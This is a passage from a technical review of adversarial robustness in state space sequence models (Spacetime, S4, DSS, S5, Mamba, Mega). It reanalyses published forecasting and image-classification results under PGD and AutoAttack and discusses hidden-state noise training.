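Anand and Pappas trained Spacetime against attacks that had to stay below an alarm's threshold instead of within a fixed size. On electricity data, they report that this made the model about 10 per cent more robust than training against size-limited attacks. They measured robustness as the forecast error under attack divided by the size of the attack, which gave 0.35 with an alarm based on a neural network and 0.39 with size-limited attacks. But the attacks differed in size, and the error under attack included the error of roughly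 46 units that each model makes on clean data. If that error is subtracted first, the ratios become 0.28 and 0.27, and the advantage disappears.

Their other datasets allow a comparison with the model before adversarial training:

| Dataset | Clean error, before | Clean error, after | Error under attack, before | Error under attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0127 | 0.0692 | 0.0655 |
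| River flow | 10.62 | 7.35 | 12.06 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 366.1 | 380.3 | 367.2 |

Error under attack fell on all three datasets, but for river flow and births, most or all of the improvement also appeared on clean data. The error that the attack added to river-flow forecasts rose from 1.4 to 2.8. Robustness clearly improved only on the traffic data, where the attack added about 8 per cent less error.

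The gradient attacks were also weak. In a separate test with a different alarm, rescaling the input, which requires no access to the model, caused much larger errors than PGD on all three datasets. For river flow, the error under PGD was 8.89, lower than the 10.62 reported for the same kind of model on clean data.

Adversarial training had a far larger effect on image classification. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* compares three models with fixed updates (S4, DSS and S5), Mamba, and Mega, which combines a fixed update with attention. The models received MNIST digits as sequences of 784 pixels and CIFAR-10 colour images as sequences of 1,024 pixels. Attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 for digits and 0.031 for colour images. After ordinary training, every model's accuracy was below 1 per cent under AutoAttack. The next table gives accuracy after training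 with TRADES, which penalizes differences between the predictions for a clean image and its attacked copy.

| Model | Digits, clean | Digits, AutoAttack | Colour images, clean | Colour images, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 99.3 | 89.0 | 63.9 | 30.6 |
| DSS | 99.2 | 89.5 | 65.1 | 32.6 |
| S5 | 99.0 | 81.2 | 57.7 | 26.6 |
| Mamba | 98.8 | 53.0 | 60.9 | 29.9 |
| Mega | 99.2 | 11.1 | 71.0 | 37.5 |

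The digit results for S4 and DSS provide the benchmark that the Noisy RNN experiments lacked. With adversarial training, both models kept about 89 per cent accuracy under a much stronger attack, whose perturbation limit was twice the largest used in the Noisy RNN tests. The best score in those tests at their largest limit was 70.6 per cent. The architectures differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, but it suggests that adversarial training can protect a long-memory model far better than hidden-state noise alone. On colour images, however, adversarial training reduced S4's clean accuracy from 78.8 to 63.9 per cent.

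After training on PGD attacks without the TRADES penalty, S4 correctly classified 99.9 per cent of PGD-attacked digits, but only 53.3 per cent of clean digits and 0.3 per cent of digits under AutoAttack. It had probably learned to recognize traces of the attack instead of the digit. Testing with PGD alone would have made the model look almost perfectly robust.

Input-dependent updates did not consistently help. Mamba did much worse than S4 and DSS on digits. On colour images, it was slightly less robust than both after TRADES training and slightly more robust after PGD training. The 2024 paper warns that errors can explode in models with input-dependent updates, and the digit scores are consistent with greater sensitivity. But the bound of Humphries and Midgley rules out unlimited error growth with sequence length in the cells it covers.

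Mega's attention improved robustness on colour images, but it also made the model overfit to the training attacks. With PGD training, its accuracy under PGD peaked at 40.5 per cent and fell to 30.7 per cent by the end of training. The paper proposes a simpler mechanism that rescales the layer's output, and reports nearly the same robustness without this overfitting.

### Noise in the inputs and in the state

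Financial data provide only minor evidence on how Mamba and Transformers respond to noise. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained both on daily stock data, but neither had useful forecasting skill. An R² of about −0.008 for stock returns means the forecasts were slightly worse than always predicting the average. If such a model's errors stay stable under noise, that does not show it can preserve useful information.

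None of the robustness experiments on state space models described here added noise to the hidden state during training. In a layer with a fixed linear update, such noise would add the same kind of penalty as in the scalar linear network. The layer could still process a whole sequence in parallel, because additive noise acts like one more input.

A Mamba layer computes α from its input, not its hidden state, so adding noise to the state leaves α unchanged in that layer. The resulting penalty would not cover the middle term of the error equation, in which a perturbation changes how much of its state the layer retains. Noise added to the layer's input would cover that term, as would state noise from one layer that reaches the input of the next. A useful experiment would compare noise in the state with noise at the input of each layer, holding clean accuracy constant.
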